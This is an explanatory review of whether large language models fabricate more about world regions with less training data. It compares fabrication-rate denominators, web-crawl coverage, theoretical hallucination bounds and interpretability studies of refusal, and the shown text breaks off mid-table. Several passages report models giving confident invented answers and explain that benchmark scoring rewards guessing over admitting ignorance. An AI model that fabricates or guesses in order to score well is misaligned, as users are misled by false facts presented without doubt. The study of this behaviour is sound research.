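# Geographic knowledge gaps in large language models: do they fabricate more about regions with less training data?

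## What counts as fabrication and how regions are compared

A geographic knowledge gap in a large language model is a difference in how well the model answers questions about different parts of the world. Researchers usually look for such gaps by asking the same question about several countries and counting the correct answers. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, once each for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly and a fifth of the Nigerian ones. The usual explanation is that models learn from text, and far more of the available text is about rich, English-speaking countries.

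Afolabi and colleagues graded both refusals and false figures as incorrect, so the other four fifths of the Nigerian questions could have been mostly refusals or mostly invented statistics that read like true ones. Their accuracy result therefore doesn't show whether models fabricate more about places with less training data. The answer to that question depends heavily on what researchers count and what they divide the count by.

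### How a model produces a false answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. After training, the model has only those numbers to work from, and answering from them alone is called recall from memory. Some products also add documents or search results to the model's input before it replies, which is called retrieval.

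This process produces a likely continuation even when the model lacks the fact. Training text repeats the capital of France so often that the right word is by far the most likely continuation. For a little-known person's birthday, the model has learned the format, a day and a month, but no pattern in language points to the correct date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Their mathematical analysis implies that a model fitted closely to its training text will make errors of this kind even if every sentence in that text is true.

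The second stage of training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help the score, so developers who tune models to score well end up with models that guess. This incentive is the same for every country, so it can explain why models fabricate but not why they would fabricate more about some regions. For that difference to arise, models may lack facts more often for some regions, or be less likely to answer "I don't know" when they lack them.

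### Four kinds of answer

A model can respond to a factual question with a correct answer, a fabrication, a refusal or a vague answer. A fabrication is a specific false answer given with no sign of doubt. In a refusal, the model says that it does not know or cannot give the fact. A vague answer addresses the subject but makes no checkable claim, for example by saying that a country's research output is "relatively low". The usual term in the literature, hallucination, is broader and covers false or unsupported output in general.

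Published grading schemes only partly match these four kinds. The most influential comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. The scheme grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps it. An answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. At that rate, counting hedged errors as fabrications would overstate the total by about a third, although the share may well differ with other models and prompts.

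*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), which found more fabrication for the Global North, uses five classes. A number within 10% of the true value is accurate, and any other number is a fabrication. The other three classes are refusals, vague answers, and answers about the wrong country, year or statistic.

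A rule like Hung's can show that a number is wrong, but not that the model made it up. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), which tested 20 models on World Bank statistics, describes an answer that was 38% off the value for the year it cited but within 4% of the following year's value. The model had apparently learned a real figure and attached the wrong date to it. This is still a fabrication under the definition above, which concerns the answer and not how the model reached it.

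The number of refusals also depends on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. Moayeri and colleagues told them to provide only the number, which left little room to express doubt. A comparison between regions can still be valid within a study that uses the same prompt for all countries, but fabrication levels from studies with different prompts are hardly comparable.

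### Three fabrication rates

Suppose that researchers ask a model 100 questions about region A, which its training text covers well, and 100 about region B, which it covers thinly. For region A the model gives 70 correct answers, 27 fabrications and 3 refusals. For region B it gives 40 correct answers, 20 fabrications and 40 refusals. The numbers are invented, and to keep things simple there are no vague answers. Researchers can turn such counts into a fabrication rate in three ways:

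- Fabrication rate per question = fabricated ÷ all questions asked
- Fabrication rate per attempt = fabricated ÷ (correct + fabricated)
- Fabrication rate when not correct = fabricated ÷ (fabricated + refused + vague)

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Fabrication rate per question | 27 ÷ 100 = 27% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Fabrication rate per attempt | 27 ÷ 97 = 28% | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |
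| Fabrication rate when not correct | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |

(Region B's two figures of 33% coincide only because it has as many correct answers as refusals.)

Which region gets more fabrication depends on the denominator. Region A has a higher fabrication rate than Region B across all questions, and a much higher rate across the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. But Region B has a higher rate across the questions the model attempts, and the model is also less accurate about it.

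The appropriate denominator depends on the concern. Someone who sends the model a long list of questions will receive more false answers about region A, but any single answer the model gives is more likely to be false if it concerns region B. The rate when not correct describes what the model does when it doesn't know the answer: for region A it nearly always gives a false one, while for region B it usually says it doesn't know. However, this last rate compares different sets of questions. The 30 that the model missed about region A are the hardest of 100 questions about a well-covered region, while the 60 it missed about region B probably include many easy ones.

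If a model never refuses and never gives a vague answer, its fabrication rates per question and per attempt both equal 100% minus accuracy, and its rate when not correct is 100% in every region. Measuring fabrication then adds no information beyond accuracy, and a regional gap in fabrication is just a regional gap in accuracy.

Published studies use all three denominators, often under the same name, "hallucination rate". *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses, and Hung does the same for what he calls the fabrication rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator of its main rate, which makes it a rate per attempt. Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions that the model got right, which is the complement of a rate per attempt. Jackson and colleagues divide incorrect answers by all answers that were not fully correct.

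As with the invented regions, the ranking of real models can reverse depending on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of those attempted. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Claude 3 Haiku declined about three quarters of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1%. Haiku gave a wrong answer to 19.6% of all questions, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o. But of the questions each model attempted, Haiku got 79% wrong and GPT-4o got 62% wrong.

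More recent systems differ in the same way. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2% against 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, the newer model fabricated answers to 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for the older one. As a share of all questions, the rates are roughly 24% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from nine points to two. On the test's current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest fabrication rate on questions not answered correctly, at 4%.

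The denominators are easy to confuse. The news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* described the company's hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of all questions, since they add up to 142%. Under the company's own definition, the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, or about 40 fabrications per 100 questions.

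### Relative error and odds ratios

Relative error is the gap between an answer and the true value, divided by the size of the true value. An answer of 40 where the truth is 44 is off by about 9%. Moayeri and colleagues instead divide the gap by the larger of the two numbers, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in a reference group. In the invented example, the odds of fabrication per question are 27 to 73 for region A and 20 to 80 for region B, so the odds ratio for region B relative to region A is 0.68.

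### How studies group countries

Researchers group countries because there are too few questions about each one to give a stable rate. Many use the World Bank's lists, which sort economies into seven regions and, separately, into four income groups by national income per person. In the bank's 2026 fiscal year, the low-income group included economies with up to $1,135 per person a year, and the high-income group included those above $13,935. Moayeri and colleagues report results for both groupings, which have the advantage of being defined by neither the model developers nor the testers.

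The regions vary widely in number of countries. North America has three (Bermuda, Canada and the United States) and Sub-Saharan Africa has 48, so one odd result affects North America's average far more. Regions also mix rich and poor countries. East Asia and Pacific, for example, contains both Japan and North Korea. Continents have the same problem, since "the Americas" includes both the United States and Haiti. The broadest grouping, Global North against Global South, separates richer from poorer countries only roughly. Hung, who uses it alongside continents, calls it a coarse binary variable that misses large differences within each half.

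Income groups are more uniform in wealth, but countries move between them, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with growth. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up a group in July 2026 after statisticians found its economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo moved up mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised income per person. Two studies of "low-income countries" may therefore cover different sets of countries.

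Grouping results by country or continent also hides differences within countries. *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about France, found that models answer questions about the capital region more accurately than questions about other regions, and that the ordering of regions was stable across three model families.

### Region and wealth as stand-ins for coverage

Coverage means how much of a model's training text concerns a place and how often that text repeats each fact about it. Measuring it requires the training text, which most developers do not release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, found companies most opaque about training data and computing power; their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. So researchers compare regions or income groups and assume that coverage varies with them.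 Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the availability of training data plays a large role in the gaps they found, but they point out that World Bank figures exist for every country and that many models have probably trained on them.

With fully open models, researchers can check measures of coverage such as national wealth against the training text itself. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted how often the names of 215 countries and territories occur in the training text of the open model OLMo-2. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, yet only Luxembourg is in the World Bank's high-income group. A study that used wealth to measure coverage would wrongly rank Luxembourg above China. Name counts are also limited, because a country can appear often in trade news while its fertility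 rate hardly appears at all.

Language is no better as a substitute. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of which countries language datasets represent, found that Brazil and Portugal together account for about 69% of Portuguese records, which leaves about 31% for all other countries that use the language.

Online prominence does not always track model scores either. Afolabi and colleagues note that the United States is far more present online than the United Kingdom, yet the models scored almost the same on both (50.2% and 49.2% in English). They conclude that prominence cannot explain the 30-point Nigerian deficit. That seems too strong, because more text may add little beyond some level of coverage. The United States and the United Kingdom may both be above that level and Nigeria below it, and comparing only the first two cannot rule this out.

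Region and wealth, when used as stand-ins for the amount of training data, also reflect the other differences between countries, including how settled their statistics are. A model that had learned Togo's earlier population estimate would now give an answer about 13% too high. A rule that treats errors above 10% as fabrication would count that answer, however often the old figure appeared in the training text.

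## How training text covers the world and why thin coverage should raise fabrication

Language model developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Because its archives are public, researchers can measure how they cover the world, even when they can't see how a particular developer used them.

### Where web pages come from

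Common Crawl publishes statistics on the endings of the web addresses it collects. Country endings, such as .de for Germany, link about 45% of its pages to a continent. Roughly as many pages have addresses ending in .com or .net and could be from anywhere.

| Web address ending | Share of pages, 2017 | Share of pages, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 21.49% | 29.70% |
| Asia | 5.13% | 8.89% |
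| South America | 1.38% | 2.97% |
| North America | 1.15% | 1.59% |
| Oceania | 1.33% | 1.48% |
| Africa | 0.30% | 0.61% |
| .com and .net | 60.76% | 44.95% |

Africa's share has doubled since 2017, but Germany's domain, .de, still has seven times as many pages (4.37%) as all African domains combined. The figures undercount the United States, where most websites use domains like .com and .org, so North America seems to supply fewer pages than South America.

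Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *AboutMe* by using what website owners write about themselves. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl and used software to find place names in them. This let them assign 63% of the sites to a country, compared with about 10% when they relied on address endings. Most of the sites were American or British.

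*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labelled a larger, multilingual collection, the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public datasets for training language models. Web addresses alone gave a location for about a quarter of the documents. The amount of text differed between regions by a factor of more than a hundred. Oceania had 719 million documents in English, while Middle Africa, which has several times as many people, had 20.5 million. The largest single group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546.

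These labels are rough. Even among those that Al Ghussin and colleagues rated most reliable, only 41% matched the country declared in the page's code. Their count for Middle Africa also looks odd, because English documents outnumber those in the region's main languages by about 13 to 1, although most of its countries use French or Portuguese officially. Some of these pages may have a local web address but little else to do with the region, which would make its real coverage thinner than the count suggests. Coverage of small places also tends to come from very few websites. In 34% of the language and region groups the team analysed in detail, more than half of the documents came from a single site.

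Language is just as uneven. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites used English and 6.0% used Spanish, the next most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Some languages with tens of millions of speakers have almost no pages. An automatically generated report, Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, lists Gujarati at 0.0127% of the pages in a 2026 crawl and Amharic at 0.0046%. The population total in the title is a preliminary estimate, but the page shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics. A language's small share only loosely limits coverage of the places where it is spoken, since a page in English may well be about Ethiopia.

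### What the pages are about

Coverage depends on what a page is about, and where the page comes from is only a hint of that. Text about places is not scarce overall. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 18.7% of Common Crawl documents contain geographic details such as addresses or coordinates, with little difference between English and other languages, but it did not break the figure down by region.

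Geographic coverage is easier to see in Wikipedia, because editors attach coordinates to articles about places and events. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia*, which maps 3.3 million such articles in 44 languages, shows that slightly more than half are in an area with about 2.5% of the world's land. In related research, the institute counted 14,959 articles about Antarctica, more than about any country in Africa. Japan had just over 94,000, compared with 88,342 for the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. Another institute map, *The Distribution of all Wikipedia Articles*, shows 84% of the total in Europe and North America. These counts are old (the 44-language map uses data from November 2012), and Wikipedia has grown a great deal since.

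*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) counted how often country names appear in the text used to train BERT, an early Google language model that learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP) tended to be named more often, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

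GDP measures the size of an economy, and a large country can have a high GDP while its people are poor, so this finding does not show that personal wealth is a good stand-in for coverage. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that the frequency of country names in collections of image captions correlated at 0.81 to 0.84 with total GDP but only 0.27 with GDP per person. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also reports that countries with a larger share of world GDP appear more often in five image and text collections. Language models learn mainly from other kinds of text, but the pattern fits the earlier comparison of China and Luxembourg, in which income per person was a poor guide to the number of mentions.

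Estimates for the same continent can differ widely. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of text, speech and video datasets, in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average. That is about a fifteenth of South American addresses' share of Common Crawl. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the audit covered datasets assembled for AI development rather than raw web pages, but either could be cited as "South America's share of training data".

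### What filters remove

Before training on web pages, developers use filters to discard those that look badly written, repetitive or in the wrong language. Lucy and colleagues applied ten such filters to a random page from each of their websites and compared how many pages each region lost.

The largest difference they highlight came from filtering with CLD2, a program that detects a page's language. When they removed the pages that CLD2 scored as least English, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Rules about length, repetition and symbols, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 31% of Eastern Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones.

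Part of the difference comes from subject matter. About 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group dominated by product and equipment pages, which most filters score poorly. But the language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length. They found two causes in the paragraphs that the detectors had marked as not English. Some pages mixed languages, often by giving the same content in translation. Others were in English but contained the names of people, products and places from countries where English isn't the main language. This second kind of error matters for factual coverage because a model could learn facts about Korea from an English page full of Korean names.

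However, filters can't be the main source of the imbalance. The CLD2 test removed only about 5% of all pages, and most Eastern Asian pages passed it, whereas coverage in FineWeb differs more than a hundredfold between regions. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its GDP. But they tested each filter separately, and losses could be larger when developers use several in sequence.

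Outsiders can't check any of this for commercial models, because the makers of recent ones have withheld the composition of their training data, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore don't know which filters these companies use, what they add from books, licensed archives or text written by other models, or how many times they repeat each source during training. The public statistics wouldn't show whether a developer had doubled the weight of African news or dropped it entirely.

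### Does more text lead to better recall?

By 2023, researchers had two common ways of testing whether models remember frequent facts better. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. In both studies, models answered more accurately when these counts were higher.

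Zhou and colleagues had already found a similar pattern for countries. They took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 134 countries, hid the country's name and had BERT fill it in. BERT got 42% right for countries with frequent names and 26% for those with infrequent ones. It completed a sentence about the poorest country in the world with China, India and Brazil. A multilingual version, also trained on Wikipedia in 104 other languages, was less accurate but showed a similar gap, with 29% right for high-GDP countries and 15% for low-GDP ones.

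BERT had to fill every blank with a word, so it could not decline to answer in this test. It was also biased towards frequent names in general. The ten countries it named most often made up 25% of its guesses, compared with 2% for the ten it named least often. A model that defaults to "China" will be right more often when the answer is China, so some of the 16-point gap comes from this bias rather than better knowledge of the frequent countries.

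In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether adding text about a country improves a model's answers. They picked 20 countries at random and trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each. Its performance rose by 13% on those countries and fell by 3% on the others.

Newer work uses open models, whose training text researchers can search. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one such model, OLMo, through six stages of training and compared its answers with how often each fact occurs in the text. OLMo was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, a pattern that appeared early and strengthened with training. The relationship was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 occurrences to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This may be why Afolabi and colleagues found almost no difference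 between American and British scores in any of the five languages they tested.

How often a fact appears in training text does not fully predict how a model uses it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on national capitals, using prompts that contained an answer conflicting with what the models had learned. Earlier researchers had argued that models should give the remembered answer more often for countries whose names appear often in text. Several models did not follow this pattern. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, name frequency and reliance on memory had almost no correlation. In some cases the wording of the question mattered much more, changing how often one model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. But capitals are among the most repeated facts about any country, so this test can't show much about rare facts.

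### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to false statements. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 400 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method gives an estimated 40% chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.

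A base model has finished the first stage of training but not the second. If it imitates the text well, about 40% of the birthday statements it produces will also be about people whose birthday was not in its training text. It has no information about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are false and picked at random. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which for birthdays is 1 in 364. They prove that the model's rate of false answers is at least about twice the error rate of this classifier. For a birthday it has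 never seen, the model can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so every date falls below the threshold and the true one is wrongly classified as false. If 40% of the statements concern such birthdays, the classifier gets the true half of them wrong, which is 20% of all statements, so the model's rate of false answers is at least about 40%.

The resulting lower bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

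Here, s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The error rate corresponds to the fabrication rate per question, because its denominator includes the questions the model refuses.

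As a worked example, let the share s be 10% for region A and 40% for region B. Both values are invented, because the page and name counts above don't measure how many facts appear only once. The facts are birthdays, so E is 364, and the models are perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero. In the last column, region B still has a share of 40% but a hundredth of the text.

| | Region A | Region B | Region B, less text |
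|---|---|---|---|
| Share of facts seen once (s) | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Training examples (N) | 100 million | 100 million | 1 million |
| 2/E | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 8.0% | 38.0% | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of text, the model must give false answers to at least 8% of the questions about region A and 38% of those about region B. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can come close to this limit, with error rates in this example of about 10% for region A and 40% for region B. The share of facts seen once is therefore a good estimate of the error rate as well as a minimum.

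The minimum in the last column is lower only because the proof guarantees less when there is less text. With 10,000 examples, the correction grows to about 90 points, and the bound no longer rules out any fabrication rate. The theorem is therefore least informative about the places with the thinnest coverage, although there is no reason to think that models fabricate less about them.

### How well the assumptions fit countries

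The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, so knowing one answer doesn't help with another. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the original result, gives a related condition that every statement missing from the training text must be equally likely to be true. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but national statistics don't. A model that has never seen Togo's fertility rate may know those of Benin and Ghana, or Togo's own rate from an earlier year, and can use them to make a sensible estimate. If the grader accepts answers within 10% of the true value, many such estimates will pass, and the error rate can be lower than the share of facts seen once.

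Calibration also has to hold within each region. Kalai and colleagues measure it by taking the answers to which the model gives a high probability and comparing their share of real text with their share of the model's own output. The first stage of training pushes the two shares together, because as long as they differ, raising or lowering all of those probabilities at once would improve the model's predictions. But this pressure applies to the training text as a whole, so if only a tiny part of it concerns Central Africa, a model could be badly calibrated there with little effect on its overall fit.

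The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A benchmark with one question per country gives rare facts much more weight, so a model should make more errors on it than the theorem suggests. The theorem doesn't account for mistakes in the training text or facts that can be written in several ways, both of which would also raise the error rate.

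The bound depends on repetition, not on the amount of text, which is the most important point for comparing regions. A well-covered country has more text, but it also has more people, companies and court cases that the text mentions only once. The researcher whose birthday DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times works at OpenAI, an American company, and the abundance of text about the United States did not help. But a country with little text could have a low share of facts seen once if most of that text repeats its capital and population. Thin coverage is most likely to raise this share when researchers ask the same questions about every country, because the number of facts is then fixed and less text usually means fewer repetitions of each.

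### Why guessing pays

The bound applies to base models. In the second stage of training, developers could teach a model to refuse when it lacks a fact, but tests usually reward guessing. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c points on average and refusing earns none, so answering scores better even at c = 1%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

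They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model so in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit their formula.)

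This penalty would affect well-covered and thinly covered regions differently. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each answer about region A and 30% sure of each answer about region B, and is right exactly that often. Without a penalty, it answers everything and fabricates 20 answers per 100 questions about region A and 70 about region B. With a threshold of 50%, an answer about region A still gains 0.6 points on average, but an answer about region B loses 0.4. The model therefore scores best by refusing every question about region B. It then fabricates more about region A (20 answers per 100 questions) than about region B (none), although its knowledge of both regions is the same as before.

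The reversal requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. If the model were 60% sure about region B but right only 30% of the time, it would answer, and the 70 fabrications would return. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after the second. The results are not broken down by region, so they can't show whether models are more overconfident about places they know little about.

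### When more errors become more fabrication

Thin coverage gives good reason to expect fewer correct answers, but it gives reason to expect more fabrication only if the model doesn't also refuse more often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which answers only a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, however short the list.

Correct answers, fabrications, refusals and vague answers add up to 100% of the questions. If accuracy is 30 points lower for one region than for another, fabrication per question is higher only if refusals and vague answers together rise by less than 30 points. In the earlier invented example comparing the three fabrication rates, region B's accuracy was 30 points lower but its refusals were 37 points higher, so its fabrication was 7 points lower.

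There is some evidence that refusals increase as coverage thins. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) asked models for travel recommendations and stories set in cities around the world, and counted the responses that reported an absence of information. For GPT-4 and Mixtral, such responses were more common for countries with a lower GDP per person. This correlation shows the direction of the change but not its size, and stories and travel tips differ greatly from questions with one right answer. How a model comes to refuse depends on how it internally processes a name that was rare in its training data.

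## Why recognising a name can lead a model to invent an answer

Whether a model refuses a question depends partly on whether it recognises the name in it. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. It may therefore refuse a question about an obscure town but invent an answer to the same question about a famous city, even though it knows neither answer. If this happens often, better coverage of a place in the training data could lead the model to fabricate more about it.

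The evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model. As a model processes a prompt, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Researchers use software to separate these numbers into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as Texas or a person's first name. A feature that is active during refusals might not cause them, so researchers also raise or lower its activity while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

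### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they entered "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". The name was unknown to the model, but the sentence needed a sport to complete it. When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat format, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

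In the chat version, features related to sport still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder against this. Features that respond to the chat format activated this group, so it seems to be active at the start of any conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further.

The model answered the same question about Michael Jordan correctly. Features linked to Jordan activated features that respond to familiar names and known answers, which in turn suppressed the "can't answer" features. Refusal therefore appears to be the default in this model, and recognising a name switches it off.

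Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly:

| Request | Usual answer | Change inside the model | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Refusal | Raise "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes a word like "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Raise "unknown name" features | No refusal |
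| A paper by Josh Batson | Refusal | Raise "known answer" features | A fabricated answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper Karpathy did not write | Lower "known answer" features a lot | Refusal |

The two researchers in the last rows are the most relevant to regional gaps. Karpathy is famous in AI, while Batson, one of the study's authors, is less well known. The model refused to name a paper by Batson but credited Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper that other people wrote. Some of the features that were active for Jordan were also active, though more weakly, for Karpathy. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, and then produced a plausible title from his field.

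The third row fits the explanation less well. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, raising them should have made the model refuse the question about Jordan, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The experiments show that a familiar name can switch off refusal in this model, but not how often this leads to fabrication.

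### The same signal for cities, songs and films

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar signal in smaller models and tested it on many more names. They took 7,904 cities, 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. For each city, they asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts such as its country, population and elevation. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

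Some features were active almost exclusively for known names, and others almost exclusively for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of entity, and did so best in the middle layers. In the smaller model, "San Francisco" activated the main known-name feature, while a city called "Anthon" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated the main unknown-name feature. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often for these titles, as expected if they track what a model has learned.

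The team then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, and it refused some of them. When they raised the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly all the questions about every kind of entity, including cities. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and altering the model so it could not produce the unknown-name signal reduced them greatly. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

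Very strong changes can also distort the output. One Gemma model normally answered Berlin when asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born. When the team raised the unknown-name feature moderately, the model replied that it had no access to such information. When they raised it further, still within the range used in their main tests, the model called Barnhorst a professional soccer player.

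Recognition also affects whether a model finds a fact it has learned. In the Gemma models, components called attention heads carry facts from the name in a question to the point where the model writes its answer, and certain heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the unknown-name feature, these heads drew less on known names too. Weak recognition of a place could therefore make the model both more likely to refuse and worse at recalling what it has learned.

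Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, which had not yet been trained to answer users, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat models. Training a model to refuse seems to reuse a signal it had already learned from its training text. This is one way the amount of text about a region could affect refusals, even if developers treat all regions the same. But neither study compared regions or tested questions about countries. Ferrando and colleagues included cities but did not report where they were, and the refusal experiments by Lindsey and colleagues used only people's names.

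### Names that a model half knows

The Karpathy example suggests that models may fabricate most often about names they recognise but know few facts about. Neither study measured this. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between "known" and "unknown", and a single answer about Karpathy can't establish a rate.

They did find that a model can contain information about a likely error and still answer. This test used an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, and included only questions about cities, films and songs that it had tried to answer. One feature, which is also active in texts about undisclosed or uncertain information, distinguished a wrong answer from a right one in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The team left out questions about basketball players because the model had refused almost all of them. How often a single model tries to answer evidently varies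 a lot by subject.

Asking a model whether it recognises a name is not a reliable substitute for measuring the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

### Attempts multiplied by errors

The effect of recognition is easier to see after splitting the fabrication rate per question into two parts:

fabrication rate per question = P(attempt) × P(wrong given attempt)

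P(attempt) is the share of questions the model tries to answer, and P(wrong given attempt) is the share of those answers that are false. Better coverage should raise P(attempt) and lower P(wrong given attempt), so their product, the share of all questions answered falsely, can rise or fall. The values below are invented and exclude vague answers.

| | Little-known names | Half-known names | Well-known names |
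|---|---|---|---|
| P(attempt) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
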